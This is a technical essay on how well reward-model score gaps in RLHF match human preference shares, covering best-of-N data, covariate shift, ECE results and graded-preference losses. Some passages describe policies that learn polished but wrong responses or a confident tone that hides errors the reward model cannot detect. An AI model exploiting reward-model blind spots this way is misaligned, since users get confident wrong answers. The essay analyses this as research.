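Pairs missing from the training data can also leave score gaps undetermined, even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Suppose every training pair matches two short responses or two long ones. Adding 2 to the score of every long response changes none of the predictions for these pairs, but it raises the predicted probability that a long response is preferred to an equally good short one from 50% to 88%. A new policy whose responses vary in length would produce pairs of one long and one short response, whose score gaps the training data don't determine.

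Pukdee and colleagues measure this weakness with a quantity they call connectivity. Any two score functions that the reward model could represent have a mean squared difference between their gaps on the training pairs, and another on the pairs that the model will have to judge later. Connectivity is, up to a constant factor, the smallest possible ratio of the first to the second. It is zero in the example with short and long responses, because two functions can agree on all training pairs and disagree on the new ones. If the true scores are bounded and the model can represent them, the expected squared error in the gaps is at most proportional to a term that shrinks with more data, divided by the connectivity.

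This result matters for calibration because the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve never exceeds 0.25, so a typical error of 0.4 in the gaps produces a typical error of at most 10 percentage points in the predicted probabilities. The other quantity in the analysis, the margin, is the size of the true gap. A wide margin makes ranking mistakes less likely, since an error flips a pair only if it is larger than the gap, but it doesn't make the estimated gap more accurate.

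They tested the theory by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and evaluating them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% of the test pairs correctly. The model trained on SHP, which had higher connectivity to the test pairs but narrower margins, ranked 78% correctly. Models trained on two datasets focused largely on safety, with much lower connectivity, reached 74% and 75%. The test labels came from another reward model. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether low connectivity made the score gaps too wide or too narrow.

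### Targets learned from best-of-N data

Developers often build preference data by drawing N responses from a policy, called the base policy, and pairing the best one with a rejected response. Pukdee and colleagues worked out which scores a Bradley-Terry fit learns from such data. Their exact result is for a simplified process that draws the rejected response independently from the base policy and assumes that no two responses are equally good. The learned score is then the logarithm of a response's probability as the best of N divided by its probability under the base policy. If the base policy spreads its probability over many responses, so that no single one is likely, the gap is approximately

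(N − 1) × log(F_A / F_B),

where F_A and F_B are the fractions of the base policy's responses that are no better than A and B. The ranking is correct for any N, but the gap depends on N and on the policy. The table applies the formula to the same two responses under a weaker base policy, which places them at its 90th and 50th percentiles, and a stronger one, which places them at its 50th and 10th.

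| N | Weaker base policy: gap and prediction | Stronger base policy: gap and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59, 64% | 1.61, 83% |
| 4 | 1.76, 85% | 4.83, 99.2% |
| 16 | 8.82, 99.99% | 24.1, over 99.99% |

Each person's opinion of the two responses stays the same throughout this table. The predictions are calibrated to the dataset, in that they give the probability that A is the chosen response when A and B appear together, not how often people would choose A over B if asked directly. The two responses together make up 40% of each base policy's output, but the gaps differ by a factor of nearly three because the formula uses the ratio of the two responses' shares.

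In practice, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same N draws, so the Bradley-Terry model no longer holds exactly. If the scores are bounded, the learned gaps approach those of the simplified process as N grows. The mean squared difference between the two sets of gaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is picked at random from the others. It shrinks exponentially when the rejected response is the worst of the N, in which case the simplified process also draws the rejected response as the worst of N.

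Increasing N widens all the margins but lowers connectivity, because the comparisons concentrate on a few extreme responses. On simulated data with 131,072 pairs, ranking accuracy was up to 10 points higher with N = 2 than with N = 8. Pukdee and colleagues found no such disadvantage for larger N with responses from a real language model, where 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. They therefore recommend a larger N for ranking when labels are scarce. But a developer who wants to read score gaps as preference shares has reason to prefer direct comparisons between two responses, because a larger N widens the gaps regardless of how much people actually agree.

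### Why calibration depends on the policy

Suppose a reward model gives the same score to two kinds of response. Sound responses beat a fixed reference response 80% of the time. Polished but wrong responses beat it 40% of the time, because some raters notice the errors. If 10% of the old policy's responses at this score are polished but wrong, people prefer its responses to the reference 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of the time. A score gap of 1.15 between the responses and the reference predicts 76%, so the reward model is calibrated. If 50% of the new policy's responses at this score are polished but wrong, people prefer its responses 60% of the time. The unchanged reward model still predicts 76%, so it is 16 points overconfident.

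No single gap would be right for both policies. A reward model that could tell the two kinds apart would give sound responses a gap of 1.39 and wrong ones a gap of −0.41, and would stay calibrated whatever the mix. The failure therefore occurs only when the reward model can't tell the two kinds apart and the policy changes their proportions. If a policy wrote only sound responses, it would win 80% of the time, and that same reward model would instead be 4 points underconfident.

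*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) states the argument in general form, as covariate shift under a misspecified model. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Here the policy changes the responses, but the distribution of prompts stays the same, and the probability that people choose response A over response B doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the reward function that describes human preferences.

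Let L_old(θ) and L_new(θ) be the expected Bradley-Terry losses of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs from the old and new policies. With unlimited labels on the old policy's responses, training reaches θ_old, which minimizes L_old. The best parameters for the new policy are θ_new, which minimize L_new. It follows from these definitions that

L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new).

If the reward model could represent human preferences exactly, and the old policy had some chance of writing every response that the new one writes, θ_old would also be optimal for the new policy and the two sides would be equal. Language models with standard output layers meet the second condition because they give every response a probability above zero. A real loss can therefore remain with unlimited data only if the reward model is misspecified, meaning that it fails the first condition. Ackermann and colleagues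 also conclude that training on such a reward model may not reach the best policy, however long it runs. They propose weighting each old comparison by the probability that the new policy writes its two responses divided by the probability that the old policy does.

In the example of sound and polished responses, the prediction of 76% has a loss of 0.551 on the old policy's pairs and 0.736 on the new policy's. The best available prediction for the new policy, 60%, would have a loss of 0.673, so learning from the old policy adds an avoidable loss of 0.063. Ackermann and colleagues also bound this avoidable loss by a sum of two terms. They state that both terms are positive whenever the policies differ, but in this example they are 0.184 and −0.065. Their sum is still a valid upper bound, and the inequality above doesn't depend on the signs of these terms.

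The derivation is about log loss, so it doesn't show that the reward model will be overconfident. A higher loss can come from score gaps that are too wide or too narrow, or from a worse ranking. The conclusion also depends on how badly misspecified the reward model is. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the argument with a network of four hidden units learning a bumpy reward over a two-dimensional space. It ranks the starting policy's samples accurately but gets worse as the policy moves away from that start. A large language model can represent far more, so its errors on a new policy may come more from limited data than from limited capacity.

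Scarce labels at high scores are a separate problem, which more labels on the old policy's responses would reduce. If the old policy rarely writes responses at some high score and the dataset has 20 judgments there, an observed share of 76% has a standard error of almost 10 points. In the example of the two kinds of response, a million more labels on the old policy's responses would only give a more precise estimate of that policy's true share, 76%. Developers would instead need labels on the new policy's responses, the reweighting just described, or a reward model that can separate the two kinds.

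The two problems overlap when the reward model could learn the distinction but its training data contains too few polished errors. Labeling more of the old policy's responses then helps, but slowly, because only one in ten of those at that score is a polished error.

### Whether selecting high scores must break calibration

It is tempting to think that selecting for high scores must make a reward model overconfident, because selection favors responses whose scores are too high. Whether it does depends on what the scores already take into account. Shapira and colleagues write both common forms of selection as reweightings of the starting policy. The ideal policy under the KL-penalized objective writes each response with a probability proportional to

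(probability under the starting policy) × exp(score / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. (They use β for its reciprocal.) In best-of-N, the multiplier is N × U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Both multipliers depend on a response only through its score. Two responses to the same prompt with the same score therefore keep their relative frequency, and if 10% of the responses at that score were polished but wrong before selection, 10% still are afterwards.

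Now suppose that, for every prompt and every pair of scores, people choose the higher-scoring response as often as the score gap predicts. Selection changes how often each pair of scores occurs but not how people choose within it, so the reward model stays calibrated however strong the selection is. For example, a policy might write equal numbers of responses at three score levels that beat a reference 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, as predicted. Keeping only the top level raises both the actual and predicted win rates from 75% to 90%.

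This condition is stricter than passing an ordinary calibration test. Suppose that at a gap of 1 over the reference, people agree with the reward model 84% of the time on coding prompts and 62% on creative writing, and that the two types are equally common. The pooled share is 73%, as predicted. If scores vary widely on coding prompts but less on creative ones, best-of-N will rarely select a coding response only 1 point above the reference, while a creative response with that gap may often be the best available. The selected responses with a gap of 1 then come mostly from creative writing, and agreement falls toward 62%, even though the reliability curve matched the predictions before selection.

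Random error in the scores makes the reward model overconfident about high-scoring responses even before any selection. Suppose true gaps over the reference average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent error of the same size. Among responses with an estimated gap of 2, the true gap averages 1, and people prefer them to the reference about 71% of the time, not the predicted 88%. Selecting for high scores puts more responses in that range, so the average error grows. Halving every estimated gap beforehand would lower the prediction to 73% and remove most of the error, even under selection.

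A bad trait can become more common without any loss of calibration. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in a trait's frequency on a prompt has the same sign as the trait's covariance with exp(score / β) under the starting policy. If polished errors make up 10% of responses at the highest score and 2% of the rest, a policy confined to the highest score writes them 10% of the time, more often than the starting policy did. People still prefer its responses 76% of the time, as the reward model predicts.

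Ideal selection on a single prompt therefore can't produce the jump from 10% to 50% that made the reward model 16 points overconfident. Real training can produce it because training adjusts parameters shared by all responses, rather than each response's probability separately. A confident tone that earns higher scores on some prompts may spread to others, where it hides errors that the reward model can't detect. The proportions can also change if developers use the reward model on a policy from another model family, whose typical mistakes differ from those in the training data.

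## Tests on held-out preference data

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tested reward-model score gaps against tens of thousands of held-out human choices and found close agreement. Calibration studies from 2026 report expected calibration error for newer reward models. However, they compare predictions with answers or quality labels designated as correct, so they are weaker evidence of how people's preferences split between responses.

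### Anthropic's calibration curves

Bai and colleagues usually held out 5% of their comparisons for testing, but they held out 35%, or about 49,000 of 140,000, to measure calibration more precisely. Crowdworkers collecting helpfulness data picked the more helpful of two replies. Those collecting harmlessness data tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful reply, which counted as the worse one.

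The researchers plotted how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring reply at each size of score gap. For a reward model trained and tested only on helpfulness data, the results lay close to the Bradley-Terry curve, and Bai and colleagues call such models "very well calibrated". A model trained and tested on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers agreed with its ranking a little more often than the score gaps predicted. Chance is unlikely to explain a visible difference, because if the 49,000 pairs were split equally into 20 bins, each observed share would have a standard error of at most about 1 percentage point.

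The training procedure may explain both results. Bai and colleagues typically trained for only one epoch, which gives a network little opportunity to widen the gaps between scores by fitting individual labels. Training may also end before the gaps have fully widened, which would leave the model underconfident. Comparing one epoch with several would test both conjectures.

Because the labels are human choices, these curves test preference share, averaged over all pairs with a given gap. But the researchers had dropped every comparison in which the crowdworker reported the weakest level of preference, so the shares leave out close calls. Suppose crowdworkers agree with the reward model on 73% of the remaining pairs with a gap of 1. If the dropped pairs made up a fifth of all pairs with that gap, and crowdworkers agreed with the model on 55% of them, the share over all pairs would be about 69%.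 A policy whose two responses are usually very similar would produce more close calls, so the gaps would overstate agreement by more.

The test choices also came from the same pool of crowdworkers as the training choices. When Bai and colleagues selected workers to keep on the project, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. A reward model can match the preferences of such a small group without matching those of the wider public, or even those of the researchers, who often disagreed with the crowdworkers.

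### Accuracy among high-scoring responses

Bai and colleagues also measured accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and it fell as they raised the threshold. To compare reward models, they first shifted each model's scores to the same average on the test data, which doesn't change the gap between two responses' scores.

They give three explanations. The reward model may not be capable enough to tell sophisticated responses apart. The training data contain few very good responses. Two responses that both score high usually have similar scores, so they are harder to distinguish than a random pair.

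Even a perfectly calibrated model is less accurate when two responses have similar scores. It picks the preferred response 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2, and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. If raising the threshold narrows the typical gap from 2 to 0.5, accuracy falls by 26 points even though the predicted probabilities are still correct. A reward model with limited capability can also be well calibrated if it gives nearly equal scores to responses it can't tell apart.

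A shortage of good training examples is more worrying because it makes high scores noisier, which leads to overconfidence in them. The decline in accuracy alone doesn't show how much comes from noise and how much from narrow gaps. Plotting accuracy against score gap for only the high-scoring pairs would separate the two, since only noise would put the points below the Bradley-Terry curve.

Bai and colleagues inferred that further RLHF should bring diminishing returns once a policy's scores are high enough. They also saw the decline as a reason to keep updating the reward model with comparisons of the improved policy's responses.

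They expected people to prefer a trained policy at the predicted rate only if its responses resembled the training data, the people resembled the crowdworkers, and its scores stayed within the range covered by the test. They reported significant failures when RLHF pushed scores much higher.

### ECE values from 2026

Recent studies report calibration for a wider range of models. One of them, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), uses a reward model that assigns a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 instead of the usual single score. A second version of the model receives extra training on responses labeled bad, normal or good.

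| Study | Reward models | Test set | Source of the label | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thies and colleagues | Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard | RewardBench 2, four responses per prompt | Known right answer | Charted for the ten best calibrated models |
| *RewardUQ* | Four methods, each on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B | RewardBench pairs | Response designated as better | Below 10% for all |
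| Peng and colleagues | WildReward and ArmoRM | RM-Bench, normal difficulty | Response designated as correct | 2.76% and 8.81%; Platt scaling for WildReward |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Baseline, rating model, and rating model with quality labels | RewardBench responses in three quality tiers | Quality labels verified by GPT-4o and people | 26.72%, 10.62% and 5.18% |

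None of these tests measures preference share, the proportion of people who would prefer one response to another. People helped choose or check some of the labels, but the studies treat each label as the right answer.

### How much of a low ECE is accuracy

Thies and colleagues compared reward models' rankings by ECE with their rankings on RewardBench 2. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strongest with the overall leaderboard score, but even there some models ranked higher on one measure than on the other.

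The correlation also varied by category, from strongest for safety and for spotting responses that fail to address the question to weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise, checkable constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small calculation error can make the whole response wrong, so a gradual measure of confidence predicts correctness less well there.

Part of the correlation between accuracy and ECE may come from how ECE is calculated. On pairs, ECE is at least the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, where confidence is the predicted probability for the higher-scoring response. If three reward models all have an average confidence of 95% and accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, their ECEs are at least 25, 15 and 5 points. If most models on a leaderboard have similarly wide gaps, ECE will fall as accuracy rises even if no developer has worked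 on calibration. This bound doesn't apply exactly to Thies and colleagues' results, because they pool four predictions per prompt instead of using pairs, but extra right answers still reduce overconfidence in the top response.

The appendix to their paper also leaves some doubt about how the probabilities were calculated. Its formula divides each response's score by the sum of the four scores, but a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores should be exponentiated first. With that step, the top response gets 48% whether the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0 or 2, 1, 1 and 1, because the gaps are the same. The printed formula gives it 100% in the first case and 40% in the second. If the formula is only shorthand for the exponential version, the results are unaffected.

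*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also reports lower ECE for more accurate models. On the same test, the baseline had an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6%, the rating model 10.6% and 81.0%, and the version with quality labels 5.2% and 90.9%. If each model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 96.3%, 91.7% and 96.1%. The version with quality labels would then have been about as confident as the baseline, with a lower ECE only because it was right more often.

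The 26.7% is also a poor guide to standard reward models, because the baseline is labelled Qwen-2.5-32B, the name of the underlying language model, while the paper's Bradley-Terry reward model is labelled BTRM-32B elsewhere. The 5.2% is limited too, because that version had learned the three quality tiers used in the test. An AI system supplied most of the tier labels for its general training data, with simple manual corrections. Its better calibration on tiers came with slightly worse ranking of ordinary RewardBench pairs, with 88.9% ranked correctly compared with 91.3% for the version without quality labels.

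The paper measures ECE on RewardBench, even though it leaves RewardBench out of one of its summary scores because test material is known to have leaked into training data. A reward model trained on some of the test items will be right more often when it is confident, which hides overconfidence that would appear on new responses.

### Fitted scales and cautious predictions

Peng and colleagues report an ECE of 2.76% for WildReward, a reward model trained on users' reactions in real chatbot conversations. A language model sorted these reactions into levels of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit approval. The reward score is the expected level on a scale from 1 to 4, so two scores differ by at most 3, and the difference was not meant to be a log-odds.

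WildReward's score gaps would be far too narrow to match its accuracy if they were read directly through the Bradley-Terry formula. When Peng and colleagues kept only pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half the pairs remained, and accuracy on them was 87%. Accuracy over all pairs was 77% for the smaller WildReward model and 78% for the larger one, so accuracy on the other half must have been about 67% to 70%. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts at most 55% for those pairs, because their gaps were 0.2 or less.

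Platt scaling removed this mismatch, so the ECE of 2.76% measures the calibration of the fitted curve, not the raw score gaps. The curve was fitted on the other half of the same benchmark, so the test included no unfamiliar kinds of response.

In a separate test, Peng and colleagues used 948 held-out conversations with real users to check whether WildReward scored responses that drew positive reactions above those that drew negative ones, even when the prompts were different. WildReward ranked the responses significantly better than several conventional reward models. However, the measure depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it.

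*RewardUQ* tested predictions without fitting a new scale. It compared four ways of attaching uncertainty to reward scores: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian output layer. The models in its calibration plots were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from a language model. On RewardBench, every method had an ECE below 10%. The researchers had used a stricter limit of 5% to select settings on UltraFeedback, but because both figures are upper limits, we can't tell from them whether calibration was worse on RewardBench.

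The smaller models could reach a low ECE more easily because many of their predictions were near 50%. They were slightly overconfident in their few firm predictions. Suppose a reward model predicts 52% on four fifths of the pairs and is right 53% of the time, then predicts 85% on the rest and is right 75% of the time. Its ECE is only 2.8 points, although it is 10 points overconfident on the pairs it separates most clearly, which are also the pairs that matter most in best-of-N.

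The researchers attribute the diminishing returns they saw from larger models to greater overconfidence. They base this on a ranking score that penalizes confident errors, not on the calibration plots, so it isn't direct evidence that larger models' score gaps are too wide.

*RewardUQ* also checked upper and lower bounds on each preference probability and reported an error below 1%. The error counts only observed frequencies that fall outside the bounds, so bounds that always ran from 0% to 100% would have an error of zero. The result therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how wide the bounds were.

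### Why ECE values from different test sets don't form a ranking

These figures don't establish that WildReward, at 2.76%, is better calibrated than the rating model, at 5.18%, or the models in *RewardUQ*. The tests differ in what the model predicts, whether the researchers fitted a scale, and how hard the items are.

ECE can change with the difficulty of the pairs even when the reward model's fault stays the same, for example when every score gap is twice as wide as it should be.

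| Score gap on every pair | Prediction | People who agree | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 6 points |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 8 | 99.97% | 98% | 2 points |

This reward model would appear almost perfectly calibrated on a benchmark of obvious pairs. Doubling the scale changes predictions most for moderately clear preferences, because predictions near 50% change little in absolute terms and those near 100% can hardly rise.

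ECE also depends on whether it counts the predictions for every response or only for the model's top choice. Suppose a reward model choosing among four responses gives 90% to its top choice and 3.3% to each of the others, and its top choice is right 70% of the time. If the other three are equally likely to be right when the top choice is wrong, the model's probabilities are 20 points too high for the top choice and about 7 points too low for each alternative. Pooling all four predictions, as Thies and colleagues do, gives an ECE of 10 points, while counting only the top choice gives 20.

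Benchmarks with designated answers also differ greatly from datasets of human preferences. In results that Peng and colleagues compiled, the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly on RewardBench but only 64.2% on PPE Human, a set of human preferences. For ECE to be at most 5 points on both, the model's average confidence would have to be at least 90.1% on RewardBench and at most 69.2% on PPE Human. A good ECE on RewardBench therefore doesn't show that the model is well calibrated on the human data, where its score gaps would have to be much narrower.

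Even on a single test set, comparing ECEs is fair only if researchers use the same labels, bins and treatment of scale for every model. The comparison of WildReward with ArmoRM comes closer to this standard than any comparison across the four studies. However, it measures only correctness on one benchmark, and it includes one ECE per model with no estimate of how much that value would vary in another sample.

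### Responses outside the test set

A fixed dataset can test a reward model only on the responses it contains, not on those a different policy would write. Most of the responses behind Anthropic's calibration curves came from an assistant that had not yet been trained with RLHF. For just over a third of the comparisons, the researchers had used an earlier reward model to select responses, usually from 16 candidates. They collected comparisons from RLHF-trained policies later and kept them out of this dataset. The curves therefore don't directly measure calibration on responses from RLHF-trained policies, for which reward models matter most during training. The curves also combine selected and unselected responses, and the reward model's calibration may differ between the two.

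Accuracy can change sharply when the responses have a different style, even within one benchmark. RM-Bench's hard level tests whether superficial features such as length and style mislead a reward model. Peng and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 ranked 71.9% of pairs correctly at the normal level but 42.1% at the hard level. The Bradley-Terry formula never gives the higher-scoring response a probability below 50%, so this model's ECE on the hard pairs must be at least 7.9 points. Rescaling the score gaps, for example by dividing them by a temperature fitted on the normal pairs, couldn't bring it below that.

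Bai and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested their reward models on responses written by people. The comparisons covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the researchers had decided in advance which response was better. The reward models scored that response higher in 86% of comparisons but made a few confident mistakes. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. The reward models gave a much higher score to a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors than to the better response, in which the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a web search.

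The researchers suggest that the reward models may have made these errors because they had learned only from responses written by language models. If so, they failed on an unfamiliar source of responses, and the earlier calibration curves couldn't have shown this. But crowdworkers might have preferred the fluent explanation too. Bai and colleagues didn't expect them to do much fact-checking and found that they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. If most crowdworkers would have chosen the inaccurate reply, the reward models misjudged its quality but correctly predicted the human choice. Researchers would need to ask crowdworkers to judge the same pairs to tell these cases apart, because a designated answer doesn't show which reply crowdworkers would prefer.

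## Studies that record how strong a preference is

Some preference datasets include grades for how much better a rater found the winning response, and others include many judgments of the same item. Developers have mostly used the grades to train reward models, so few studies directly compare score gaps with either measure of preference strength.

### Llama 2's ratings of single responses

In an early test at Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (*Llama 2*, 2023) asked three annotators to rate the quality of single responses on a 7-point scale, for one set of helpfulness prompts and one of safety prompts. They plotted the average reward-model score at each rating and concluded that their reward models were "well calibrated" with human preferences. They also concluded that a single response's score could measure its quality, even though they had trained the models only on pairs of responses.

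A rising average shows that better-rated responses tend to get higher scores, but not that equal score gaps mean equal differences in quality. Suppose the average scores at ratings 1 to 7 were −3, −1, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 3. The average rises at every step, but the gap between ratings 4 and 5 is 0.1, which predicts that people prefer the higher-rated response 52% of the time, while the gap between 6 and 7 is 2.6, which predicts 93%. The ratings may be uneven too, since nobody knows whether raters see the same difference in quality between 4 and 5 as between 6 and 7.

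The average can also rise because responses to easy prompts get both higher ratings and higher scores, even if the reward model is poor at ranking two responses to the same prompt. Meta's final helpfulness model ranked only 63.2% of its held-out helpfulness comparisons correctly.

Those comparisons provide more information about intensity, because annotators graded each one. The helpfulness model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of pairs graded "significantly better", 67.5% of those graded "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better" or unsure. Touvron and colleagues also report that annotators agreed with one another more often on the more distinct pairs. Intensity and preference share therefore tend to rise together in ordinary chat data, although a particular pair can be high on one and low on the other. The four accuracies correspond to score gaps of about 1.4,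 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. A gap of 3 on every "significantly better" pair would imply 95% agreement, well above the measured 81%.

### Ways of training on grades

Let g be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, and let σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The standard loss on a pair is −log σ(g). Developers have changed this loss in several ways to use grades of preference strength.

- **Margin loss:** −log σ(g − m), where m is larger for stronger grades. Touvron and colleagues tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for their four grades, and a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0.
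- **Scaled loss:** −m × log σ(g), with m equal to 1, 2 or 3. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced this version at the chip company NVIDIA. It has the same effect as repeating a strongly graded pair two or three times in the data.
- **Soft labels:** −p × log σ(g) − (1 − p) × log σ(−g), where p is a probability that the developer assigns to each grade, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 from strongest to weakest.
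- **Ordinal loss:** −log[σ(u − g) − σ(l − g)], where l and u are the lower and upper thresholds for the grade the rater gave. Training learns the thresholds along with the scores.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proposed the ordinal loss in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They object that the other three losses don't model how people assign grades, so developers must pick margins, weights or probabilities by intuition and pick them again whenever the grading scale changes. In their model, a rater perceives the true gap plus random noise and reports the grade whose range contains the result. With thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 and no ties, a perceived gap of 1.4 in favor of A becomes "A is better" and one of −0.3 becomes "B is slightly better".

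The losses affect calibration to preference share differently. Suppose 73% of raters choose A over B, which corresponds to a gap of 1. The table gives the gap that minimizes average loss and the preference probability it implies under the Bradley-Terry formula, first if every rater on both sides says "much better" and then if they all say "slightly better".

| Loss | All say "much better" | All say "slightly better" |
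|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00, 73% | 1.00, 73% |
| Margin (3 and 1) | 3.54, 97% | 1.65, 84% |
| Scaled (3 and 1) | 1.00, 73% | 1.00, 73% |
| Soft labels (0.95 and 0.75) | 0.89, 71% | 0.47, 62% |
| Ordinal (thresholds 0, 1 and 2) | 2.56, 93% | 0.24, 56% |

The margin loss makes the reward model overconfident in both cases. Soft labels make it underconfident, because they add an assumed chance of the opposite choice when the data already include opposite choices. The ordinal loss widens or narrows the score gap to bring it closer to the reported intensity. The top grade has no upper threshold, so its ordinal loss is exactly a margin loss whose margin is the learned threshold. For weaker grades, the upper threshold penalizes gaps that are too wide.

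The ordinal model implies a fixed relation between the share of raters who prefer a response and the intensity of their preference, so it can't fit a pair on which raters are divided but all feel strongly. With these thresholds, a gap of 1 implies that 27% of raters call A much better and 5% call B much better. If raters follow that pattern, the ordinal gaps are calibrated to preference share as well. Otherwise, the fit is a compromise between share and intensity.

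The scaled loss preserves the share only because both sides in the example feel equally strongly. If the 73% say "slightly better" and the 27% say "much better", the second group's choices count three times as much and the implied probability for A falls to 47%. With the grades reversed, it rises to 89%. The scaled loss then reproduces a share weighted by intensity. This corrects for the way pooled choices from groups with different preferences can misstate average intensity, and it may be closer to what a developer wants, but it no longer predicts how often people choose A.

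### The split in Llama 2's scores

When Touvron and colleagues added margins, the reward scores on their test set split into two clusters, and the larger margins made the split stronger. They recommended more work on reward calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the reward distribution.

The calculation behind the table suggests one mechanism. If the margin is 3, 60% of raters choose A, and every rater calls the difference large, the optimal gap is 2.3. That gap implies a 91% probability that A is preferred. An even split still gives a gap of 0. A modest majority is therefore enough to push the two responses' scores far apart, and few strongly graded pairs end up with moderate gaps. The example overstates the effect in ordinary data, where people usually grade close pairs as close and the margin is then small or zero.

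The margins did slightly improve ranking accuracy. On Meta's helpfulness test set, average accuracy rose from 62.5% without a margin to 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins improved accuracy on "significantly better" pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but accuracy on "negligibly better" pairs fell from 54.5% to 54.3%.

### Ranking gains from graded losses

Scaling the loss outperformed adding a margin in NVIDIA's comparison. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,766 graded pairs and tested it on RewardBench. The standard loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. The gain came from safety prompts and difficult chat prompts, while the reasoning score fell from 97.9 to 96.0. When they started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7 for the standard loss, 93.0 for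 the margin loss and 93.7 for the scaled loss.

NVIDIA's next dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has over 40,000 graded pairs on general, scientific, coding and multilingual tasks. In the paper of the same name, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the scaled loss for their conventional reward models because of the earlier result. Their best models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, but this doesn't add evidence for scaling because the paper compared datasets, not losses.

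The advantage of scaling over margins looks less secure in experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues. They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two NVIDIA datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, so each loss has 12 averages. Margins beat scaling in 5 of the 12. The ordinal loss with symmetric thresholds, which requires equal and opposite gaps for "A is much better" and "B is much better", came first in 7. Scaling came first in 2, and margins, soft labels and another ordinal variant came first in 1 each.

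The exact grades may matter little for ranking. In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues moved every training label up or down one grade at random. The RewardBench average was 84.6%, against 84.3% with clean labels. Replacing every label with a random one cut the average to 53.2%. They credit the learned thresholds with absorbing the one-grade errors, but those errors went in both directions, so there was no consistent bias to absorb. A simpler explanation is that the labels mattered mainly for showing which response was better.

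These results concern ranking accuracy, but Afsharrad and colleagues also claim that their ordinal model is better calibrated, because its mistakes were milder. On RewardBench it made 282 errors, compared with the standard model's 433, and when it was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by an average of 0.501, compared with 3.827. Making fewer errors is a real improvement in ranking, but the smaller average gap could come entirely from a smaller score scale. Dividing all the standard model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average gap to 0.50 without correcting any errors.

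The scale of the ordinal scores also depends on how strong a penalty the developer sets. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the scores place every training pair within the right thresholds, multiplying scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on the squared thresholds, which keeps both finite. A stronger penalty gave somewhat smaller rewards in their experiments. They selected models by ranking accuracy on validation pairs, so the procedure doesn't tie the final scale to how often people agree.

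### Predicting the grade itself

Afsharrad and colleagues tested intensity more directly by using the gap between a reward model's scores to predict the preference grade. They used 448 held-out pairs from NVIDIA's earlier dataset and seven grades, ranging from one response being much better, through equal, to the other being much better. The ordinal model predicted the exact grade on 29.7% of pairs and was within one grade on 72.5%. For reward models trained with the other losses, the researchers fitted thresholds after training. The best of these models predicted the exact grade on 16.1% of pairs and was within one grade on 48.7%. The researchers concluded that fitting thresholds after training can't recover the information learned during joint training.

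Always guessing "equal" does better than those baselines. Wang and colleagues report that about 22% of pairs in the full dataset had an overall grade of "equal" and another 33% were one grade away. If the held-out pairs are typical, this guess would be exactly right for about 22% of them and within one grade for about 55%. The ordinal model clearly beats this guess, so the model's gaps carry information about preference strength.

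The other models' poor results probably come more from how the thresholds were fitted than from the models themselves. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds on the same pairs used to train the reward models, and repeated training can widen the score gaps on those pairs well beyond the gaps on new ones. The margin model's predictions were within one grade on 77.8% of the training pairs but only 48.7% of the held-out pairs. Fitting the thresholds on separate pairs, as a calibration test requires, would make the comparison fairer.

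### Whether a grade means the same thing everywhere

All of these losses treat "much better" as the same amount of preference, regardless of the rater or the prompt. Raters agree only moderately on grades. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five annotators graded each pair from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalizes large differences more heavily than small ones.

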